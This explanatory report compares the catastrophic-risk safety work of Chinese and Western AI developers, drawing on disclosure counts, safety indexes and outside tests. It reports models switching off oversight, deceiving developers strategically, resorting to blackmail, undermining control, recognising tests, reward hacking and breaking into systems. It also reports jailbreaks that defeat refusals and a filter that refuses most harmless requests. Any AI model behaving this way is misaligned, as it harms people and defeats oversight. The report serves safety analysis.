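# Why Chinese AI developers do less visible work on catastrophic risk than Western ones

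## The companies, the kinds of safety work and the explanations on offer

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones on the benchmarks that Qian discusses in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Many researchers think that such models could raise catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. The harm might come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

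Frontier-safety work is the testing, research and safeguards that developers aim at these dangers. Chinese companies do less of it publicly than the leading American companies, and their models refuse fewer dangerous requests. The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. As a first indication, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. People who follow Chinese AI closely give quite different explanations for the gap.

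### The companies

Four of the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis looked at are large technology groups with established businesses outside AI models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops the Qwen models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in September 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant and builds the models behind it. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, develops Hunyuan. Baidu, a search company, makes Ernie, and its chief executive was a prominent advocate of closed models until the company released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025.

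The other five are start-ups. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. The state now owns part of it, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's yearly AI conference. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, whose strengths are coding and using software tools. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. MiniMax sells subscriptions to its models, including one at $1,500 a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse*. StepFun is one of the six young companies, along with Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, that commentators call China's AI tigers.

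Larger companies have the resources to do more. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as short of computing power and therefore focused on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has its own cloud and can maintain many models at once. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a summer 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, host Nathan Labenz says the large companies seemed more inclined than the start-ups to do safety work, though he could not say exactly why. They may have more to lose if they displease the government, more money, or older habits of caution.

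The Western developers in the comparison are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, with the French company Mistral as a useful extra case. Averages across this group are misleading because its members differ widely. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), scored higher than xAI (0.65). DeepSeek scored 0.47 and Mistral came last at 0.33. The index did not cover Microsoft or the remaining six Chinese companies. Labenz similarly thinks the American lead in safeguards would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic.

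### Kinds of safety work

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out catastrophic acts or materially help with them. In cybersecurity, testers can have a model look for unknown flaws in real software and write programs that exploit them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of such flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. In biology, the equivalent test is whether novices with the model get further than novices without it.

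These test results are supposed to change what a company does next. Some companies publish a frontier safety framework, which states in advance which capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index has one. The closest Chinese example is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*).

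Companies can withdraw the promises they make in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line.

A system card reports the results of a model's safety tests when the model is released. OpenAI's card for o1 rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and reported that it tried to switch off its oversight mechanism in 5% of cases. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, cites both results as examples of companies documenting the dangers of their own products.

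Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm: training it to refuse, filtering its output, monitoring users and limiting access. When Labenz asked sensitive questions in several Chinese apps, an answer would start to appear and then a refusal would replace it, because a separate monitor had cut off the underlying model. The same machinery can block questions about Taiwan or about nerve agents, so the existence of a filter does not show which dangers the company had in mind. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

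Alignment researchers try to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Singer cites, Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research found that Anthropic's model, Claude, strategically deceived its developer in 12% of cases when it expected its answers to be used for further training. Such work shows developers what could go wrong in more capable systems and gives them something to fix, though it doesn't protect anyone directly.

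Releasing a model with open weights limits what the other safety measures can achieve. The weights are the trained parameters that determine a model's output, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model. DeepSeek released R1 this way. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that a user who holds the weights can easily remove the model's refusals, and that the developer cannot take the model back. OpenAI can monitor the users of its own service and ban some of them, but DeepSeek cannot do this when R1 runs on somebody else's server.

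### What a company does, what it publishes and how its models behave

Claims about Chinese AI safety often treat a company's publications as evidence of its conduct, or its conduct as evidence of how its models behave. DeepSeek shows how much these can differ. The company says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and has internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report. Yet the report DeepSeek released with V3.2 in December 2025 contained no safety tests. Transformer called this a serious failing but conceded that DeepSeek might have run the tests without publishing the results.

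SemiAnalysis built its count around this distinction, accepting only specific results for a named model and giving no credit for general statements about safe training. It also warned that a developer may have run a test without publishing the result. The count is therefore good evidence of what developers publish, but only indirect evidence of the safety work they do.

A company can also change its conduct without leaving much trace in its publications or models. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. That is a real organisational step, but the department may work on dangerous capabilities, fraud or political content, and outsiders will not know which until it publishes something or ByteDance's models start to behave differently.

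The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Alibaba Cloud an F for risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, and a C- for current harms, which is based partly on how models score on safety benchmarks. On current harms it beat Meta (D-) and xAI (F). That category also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, so it is not a clean measure of how models respond to dangerous requests, but it suggests that a company can publish little and still have models that behave tolerably well. Results also depend on how the models are tested. Concordia AI uses the developer's own service wherever possible, including any filters, while other testers run the bare weights. The same Chinese model could therefore do fairly well when tested through the company's service and badly when tested on its weights alone.

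### The explanations

Seven explanations come up repeatedly. They are not exclusive, and some of them probably work together.

- State-defined safety: the Chinese government decides what safety means, under a word (*anquan*) that also covers security, and companies leave the setting of standards to it.
- Price competition, scarce chips and open weights: companies that sell cheaply and lack computing power spend what they have on capability, and publishing the weights reduces what safeguards can achieve.
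- Being behind the frontier: Chinese developers assume that if a given level of capability were dangerous, the American models that reached it first would already have shown it.
- No effective-altruist community: China lacks the movement, built around using evidence and reasoning to do the most good, that supplied much of the early money and staff for Western AI safety.
- Culture: Chinese traditions of thought make people less inclined to see AI as a possible catastrophe.
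- Scientists' weak hold on companies: prominent Chinese scientists do worry about catastrophic risk, but they have little say over what companies release.
- Unseen work: Chinese companies test more than they publish, some of it through state bodies such as CAICT, a government think tank whose call for companies to register for its 2026 assessments is the subject of ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

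### How to tell them apart

Almost any of these explanations can sound convincing about "China" as a whole, but they predict different things about particular companies and dates. The table sets out what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main reason for the gap.

| Explanation | Chinese companies that should do more | Western companies that should do as little | What should change over time |
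|---|---|---|---|
| State-defined safety | Those with the biggest public services; all of them wherever a rule demands it | None for this reason | Practice shifts soon after official rules cover catastrophic risk |
| Price competition, scarce chips, open weights | Rich groups with their own cloud; companies that keep their best models closed | Poorer companies and those that release weights, such as Mistral | Work grows with revenue and chip supply, or as companies close their models |
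| Being behind the frontier | Those with the most capable models | Followers, such as Mistral, or Meta in its Llama years | Work begins when models reach the level at which American companies added safeguards |
| No effective-altruist community | Those with staff or partners from international safety groups | Those with few ties to the movement | Slow growth, after new funding and new organisations appear |
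| Culture | No clear pattern | Hardly any | Little change within a decade |
| Scientists' weak hold | Those with worried researchers in senior posts | Those with thin safety teams, such as xAI | Work grows when researchers gain a say over releases |
| Unseen work | Those that test most, whatever they publish | Those that test privately and publish little | Publication jumps once someone requires it; model behaviour barely moves |

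Comparing big groups with start-ups is a poor way to test whether a shortage of resources explains why some companies do less safety work. If Labenz is right that the big groups do more, the reason could be their money or their greater exposure to regulators. Z.ai is a better test. It is a start-up with limited computing power, yet it scored level with Alibaba Cloud in the index and was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Singer notes that it was also the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on frontier risk, at the summit of May 2024. A shortage of resources does not explain this record, but contact with people abroad who care about these risks might.

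The index does not show the fairly clean split between countries that one would expect if culture were the explanation. Mistral ranks below all three Chinese companies, and xAI ranks below two of them. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Technical lag probably doesn't explain this, because xAI's best model was roughly level with those of the other American leaders on the December 2025 leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Lag is a better explanation for Meta. Labenz, who once briefly tested a model for the company, thinks that Meta reasoned in its Llama years much as Chinese start-ups do now: OpenAI's models had been public at the same level for a year, and nothing terrible had happened.

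The timing of recent safety measures in China fits two explanations. The standards committee TC260 issued a second version of its AI safety framework in 2025, with a fuller discussion of catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a third version followed in September 2026. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that same month, and in October it reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's help with offensive cyber work. If the state defines what counts as safety, the companies may have been following officials. If Chinese developers do less because they lag in capability, their models may have only just become good enough to worry them. Testing these explanations requires comparing Chinese and American companies at the same level of capability rather than on the same date, and looking for steps that companies took before any official asked.

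A binding rule would be a better test of whether companies are doing safety work they don't make public. Chinese regulators already require extensive testing for political content, and *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that they have the legal authority and the capacity to require tests for dangerous capabilities too. If they did so and companies produced results for existing models within weeks, that would suggest the companies had already been doing this work privately. Companies that needed a year to hire people and build the tests had probably not been doing it before.

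The comparison covers only nine Chinese companies and about seven Western ones, so a single case can make an explanation look much better or worse than it is. The possibility that companies do safety work they don't publish also has to be considered early, because the more of the gap it accounts for, the less is left for the other six explanations.

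## What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

Disclosure is the easiest part of the gap to count, because anyone can look for published test results. SemiAnalysis's autumn 2026 count covers nine Chinese companies, but its headline figure of 3.6% needs some explanation.

### 31 results for 857 releases

SemiAnalysis reviewed models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Arab48 reports that 741 of the 857 releases were product models and 116 were research models. The researchers recorded each model's public release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

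A result counted only if it was a number or a substantive finding about a named model. It could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. According to The Indian Express, 31 releases had such a result, but only nine of them, or 1.1% of all releases reviewed, had one available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with statements too general to count.

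The definition counts a toxicity score the same as a test of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so at most 31 releases have published dangerous-capability results, and the true number could be far lower.

The definition is strict about model variants. If a company tested its main model and published the result, SemiAnalysis did not credit other sizes and versions of that model. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough safety report on only the largest scores one out of eight, while a company that releases a single large model with the same report scores one out of one. Alibaba, which maintains many Qwen models at once, may therefore look worse on this measure than a start-up with one main model. SemiAnalysis warned readers not to rank the companies' safety by these percentages, because the companies name their versions and sizes differently.

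### Flagship models and the missing American figure

A share covering only the most capable models would be more useful than the 3.6%, because those models matter most for catastrophic risk. Counting variants separately is still reasonable, since a small model may refuse less reliably than the large one it came from.

That share can't be calculated from SemiAnalysis's totals, but they do show how much the figure depends on which models are counted. Excluding research models would raise it only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models. Excluding small variants could raise it much more. If each of the nine companies had released ten flagship models since 2021, and all 31 results belonged to flagships, the share would be about 34%, and the share with results at launch would be at most 10%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because ten is a guess and some of the 31 results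 may well belong to lesser models.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though a company may have published tests in one of these areas. This finding does not depend on how variants are counted. It is stronger evidence of a gap in frontier-safety disclosure than the 3.6% figure because it specifically concerns frontier models and catastrophic risks.

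SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, but far from every release of every size since 2021. Google, Meta and Microsoft have also released small models and research models, and the rule against extending a result from one model to its relatives would lower their shares too. An American figure calculated the same way would very probably be above 3.6%. This evidence doesn't show whether it would be 10% or 60%, so it can't support claims that American companies disclose some particular multiple of what Chinese companies do.

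Another problem is that the count begins in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few developers anywhere published safety results for a language model. Pooling those years with 2026 hides any recent improvement or decline.

### Danger signs outside the safety reports

Chinese companies report some risky AI behaviour in technical papers, as problems that engineers ran into during training. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched such papers for admissions about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and in some cases crashed the company's internal infrastructure. None describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused a security incident at another organisation.

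The common topic is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing what the developer wanted. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, which concluded that optimising for long enough towards an imperfect goal inevitably leads to reward hacking. This is a frank statement about an alignment problem, but SemiAnalysis would probably not count it unless it came with a specific safety result for a named model.

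OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, although no comprehensive federal law required them to tell the public. Perhaps no Chinese company has had such an incident, or one has and has not disclosed it. Colville notes that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests.

Z.ai tried a more direct form of disclosure by keeping a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it claimed were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Colville concludes from this that the government can close such a channel even when a company wants to keep it open. The example is imperfect because there are sound security reasons to control how dangerous flaws are disclosed, but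 the list was also one of the few places where outsiders could see what a Chinese model could do in cybersecurity.

Chinese institutions outside the nine companies publish fuller results. Shanghai AI Lab has published evaluations of frontier risks that AI Frontiers says build on the best practice elsewhere. The Cognitive Revolution cites a Concordia AI database in which Chinese safety papers rise from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. Since Chinese researchers know how to run and write up such tests, a lack of expertise in the country is a poor explanation for the companies' silence.

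According to ChinAI, companies can also register their models for assessment by CAICT, a government think tank, which then issues certificates and publicises the results. SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, so it could have missed a result that only CAICT published.

### Two sets of promises

Chinese companies have promised to publish more than they have. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Z.ai signed in Seoul, and other Chinese companies joined later.

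According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was patchy. Z.ai still had not published a framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. That summer, the Institute was also still urging Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed a Chinese set of promises, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models adversarially before release and be more open about how they handle risk. The aims resemble those of the Seoul commitments, but these promises are easier to accept and much harder for outsiders to check, because a company can keep them without publishing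 any threshold at which it would stop.

DeepSeek signed safety commitments in 2024, but its V3.2 report, published a year later, contains no safety tests. The company also did not sign when others renewed the commitments at Shanghai's AI conference in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents Chinese safety institutions abroad. The new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek's absence could have many explanations, and the company may well do some of what it promised in 2024 without disclosing it.

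### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index comes closer to comparing flagship models. Its reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. For risk assessment, they judged what testing each company had done on its current flagship, not what it had promised. The six indicators in this area include dangerous-capability evaluations, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders before release.

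The Future of Life Institute gave its expert reviewers no fixed weights for the indicators. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew, and the Institute averaged the grades. The table shows the three areas most relevant to disclosure, along with the overall scores from July and from the previous edition in December 2025.

| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
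|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | not graded | 0.33 |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, while all five American ones passed, though xAI only barely. Mistral was the only Western company that did as badly as the Chinese ones. The overall ranking makes this national difference in dangerous-capability testing less clear because it places xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. xAI ranked that low mainly because of its failing grade for current harms.

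All three Chinese scores fell between the two editions, while the top three companies' scores barely changed. The Institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use and brought in a new reviewer, so a drop of a tenth or two means little. DeepSeek lost more than half its score, which is harder to attribute to these changes.

The index relies heavily on public documents. The Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does poor safety work or discloses its work poorly, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that tests thoroughly but discloses nothing will therefore get a bad grade. Companies could have corrected this by answering a 35-question survey sent out in April, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not respond.

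Part of the index also favours companies that take part in Western initiatives. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as reporting to the G7, signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the Institute's own survey. Chinese companies have less reason to do some of these things. The Institute tried to compensate by giving reviewers an account of Chinese regulation, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. None of those five indicators counts towards risk assessment, so they cannot explain the Chinese companies' failing grades there, although undisclosed testing could.

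### Meta, xAI and Mistral

The weaker Western companies publish something about catastrophic risk, with the partial exception of Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats. It also pays outsiders to report flaws relevant to catastrophic risk. The reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows the framework.

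xAI has a framework and has published some dangerous-capability results, which is more than the three Chinese companies could show the panel. But the reviewers found large holes in the tests, including no data on whether its models can do AI research, and no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. xAI also failed to return the Institute's survey for the first time since the index began. A reader of its framework learns what xAI says it worries about and very little about what would make it hold a model back.

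Legal pressure explains some of this Western disclosure. The Institute linked the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in American and European law. SemiAnalysis found no equivalent requirement in China, where binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. A company that cares little about safety may publish a framework because the law requires one, so xAI's higher grade for frameworks than Z.ai's is weak evidence that xAI cares more about safety.

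Legal requirements only partly explain these differences. Mistral came last even though it works under European rules, and its leaders have consistently played down frontier risk. Z.ai answered the survey although it faced no such rules.

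## How well the models' safeguards hold in tests

Outsiders can test a model whether or not its developer publishes anything, and open-weight models are especially easy to obtain. In 2026, government institutes, nonprofits and security companies tested at least six Chinese models. The testers usually got help with dangerous tasks, though the results depended heavily on how they asked and how they accessed the model.

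### Offensive cyber work

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the results a week after the model's release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

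Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The leading American models averaged 76% and reached that outcome on 20 of the 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests that Kimi K3 could take over a small, poorly protected system if someone gave it a way in.

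UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during their tests. Their evaluation provides no American refusal rate for comparison, because they switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do. The public versions of those models have the safeguards switched on.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, compared refusals by GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks, which involved knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. The models differed much less in capability, with GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude on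 these tasks.

CAISI's (2026) separate assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable, as the model seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But CAISI too found that the safeguards allowed help with exploit development, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American reference models. Z.ai may therefore have done more than its Chinese competitors to protect the model against manipulation, while counting very few requests as dangerous.

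Refusing more requests can do harm, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders often need to reproduce an attack to stop it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate the benefit to defenders, because attackers change tactics faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond. Even if he is wrong, a model that refuses nothing in a set of offensive cyber and biology tasks does not distinguish between defenders and attackers.

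### Direct requests and determined attackers

Some Chinese models refuse nearly every openly dangerous request but comply when a tester tries to get around the refusal. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found this pattern in DeepSeek V4 Pro (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). It tested the model through DeepSeek's official API, which lets outside developers connect their software to the model. The model blocked every direct request concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. When testers tried to get around its safeguards, they failed 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

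None of the attacks took an attacker more than about two and a half hours. One had already circulated as an attack on DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without any change. Because that attack was already public, DeepSeek did not need original safety research to deal with it. Struppek and colleagues also found that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding after the jailbreak.

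FAR.AI got a similar result from a newer model whose developer had taken a visible precaution. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Two weeks later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when attacked. Moonshot's precaution could still help against cyberattacks. If the company really removed some of the model's hacking skill, a jailbroken Kimi might comply with a request for help with a cyberattack but do it badly. That would not protect anyone against its help with chemistry or biology.

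The security company Mindgard had warned Moonshot about two earlier models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. In July, Mindgard found that it could get them to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations, according to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, but said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Moonshot then began an internal review. Moonshot told Mindgard that in its own tests, its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests.

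Moonshot's reply and Mindgard's findings could both be accurate. Judging by FAR.AI's results, a company that tested K3.1 Pro only with direct requests would also find a high refusal rate. The reply is weak evidence that Moonshot tests for dangerous requests internally, and the two months it took to respond are evidence that it had no reliable way of handling reports from outsiders. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work, so it is unclear how dangerous the answers were.

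### Weights, API and app

A company writes the model's standing instructions in its own app and can filter both questions and answers. Outside developers who use the API have more control over those instructions, and the company may filter questions and answers less there. Downloaded weights come with none of the company's filters.

FAR.AI's results may not all apply to DeepSeek's consumer app. Two of its three attacks on DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on access that an API provides but a consumer app normally doesn't. The third only required sending the model a message, so it might also have worked in the app unless DeepSeek's filters caught the output.

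*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent audit, measured how much the way users access a model can matter. It tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's servers with the company's filter running, and then the official weights on another company's servers without the filter.

| Kimi K3's behaviour | On Moonshot's servers | Weights on another company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful requests | 98% | 86.5% |
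| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempted persuasion aimed at undermining control | 7% | 95% |

Moonshot's filter looks strict but crude. It blocked most of the harmless requests and returned nothing for 93% of a set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. A tester who used only Moonshot's service might conclude that Kimi K3 was overcautious, but when run directly from its weights, the model answered nearly all harmless requests and about one harmful request in seven.

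Besides the difference in filtering, Kimi K3 reasoned step by step before answering on Moonshot's servers but not on the other company's. Agarwal attributes the fall in honesty to the missing reasoning. The filter, the reasoning or both could explain the blackmail and persuasion results. The audit is also one person's work, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between the columns.

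The relevant test result depends on the danger. For a teenager using the Kimi app, the behaviour of the filtered service matters most. Tests of the bare weights are more informative about catastrophic risk, because a group that wanted help with a biological weapon could choose whichever route had the weakest safeguards.

### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Most of these tests cover one or two models on a particular date. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is more useful for trends, because it applies the same benchmarks to many developers' models. According to the Cognitive Revolution, it now covers 47 models and five domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

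The monitor gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability benchmarks test skills such as exploiting software vulnerabilities and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For safety, Concordia AI measures whether a model refuses harmful questions about biology and chemistry, whether it withstands 31 known jailbreak methods, and how honest it is. A risk index combines the two scores, so a highly capable model with weak safeguards ranks as riskier than an equally capable one with strong safeguards.

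Concordia AI published its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. They covered 15 developers but did not yet include manipulation. Weak safeguards were widespread. On one benchmark of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks, and their risk indices stayed low in every domain.

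Among Chinese models, the risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax for cyber, biological and chemical misuse rose early in the year and then fell, but Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology over the year. The steep rise in loss-of-control risk came from xAI's Grok, an American model family.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Three months later it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing an important threshold. These findings are compatible because the indices also depend on capability. A model can refuse more harmful requests than its predecessor and still be riskier if it is much better at the tasks it doesn't refuse. Concordia AI also launched a new version of the monitor in July, and changes in the monitor's method may account for part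 of the rise.

A model can score well on tests of its misuse safeguards and still fail against a determined attacker. Agarwal ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on four models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro resisted them best, ahead of Kimi K3, an older GPT model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But FAR.AI jailbroke the same DeepSeek model almost every time. Developers can train a model to resist well-known attacks without making it robust against others.

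Loss of control is harder to measure than misuse, so the stagnation is harder to interpret. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Other testers place models in fictional situations that threaten the models' goals or continued operation, and look for behaviour such as blackmail. Agarwal found that DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail in 98% of runs, compared with 13% for the older GPT model and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

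Models often recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. The Singapore lab Neo Research found signs of this recognition in 60% of cases for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that relayed a South China Morning Post report. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, not better alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a Western model, recognised the test in 61% of runs in Agarwal's audit. Recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. Kimi K3's weights usually produced a statement that the blackmail scenario was a test, but still produced blackmail in about a quarter of runs.

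### Do OpenAI and Anthropic carry the American average?

Labenz claims that the American lead would be slim without OpenAI and Anthropic. Comparing the average for the large American developers with and without those two companies provides a rough check of this claim.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, for an earlier edition of its index. The companies differed most on the benchmark's HarmBench section, where OpenAI scored 0.98 out of 1, Anthropic 0.92, Meta 0.66, Google 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 0.47 and xAI 0.40. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives preliminary safety scores for newer models, with Claude and GPT models at the top and Google, DeepSeek and xAI close together below them.

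The table also includes the Future of Life Institute's overall grades for company practice, from the July 2026 index and the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The figures are simple averages across companies, and the EuroSafeAI averages use each company's best model.

| Measure | American companies | Without OpenAI and Anthropic | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, late 2025 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.47 (DeepSeek only) |
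| HELM Safety overall, late 2025 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 (DeepSeek only) |
| EuroSafeAI, early 2026 | 75 | 72 | 73 (DeepSeek only) |
| Company practice, July 2025 | 1.76 | 1.35 | 0.50 (Z.ai, DeepSeek) |
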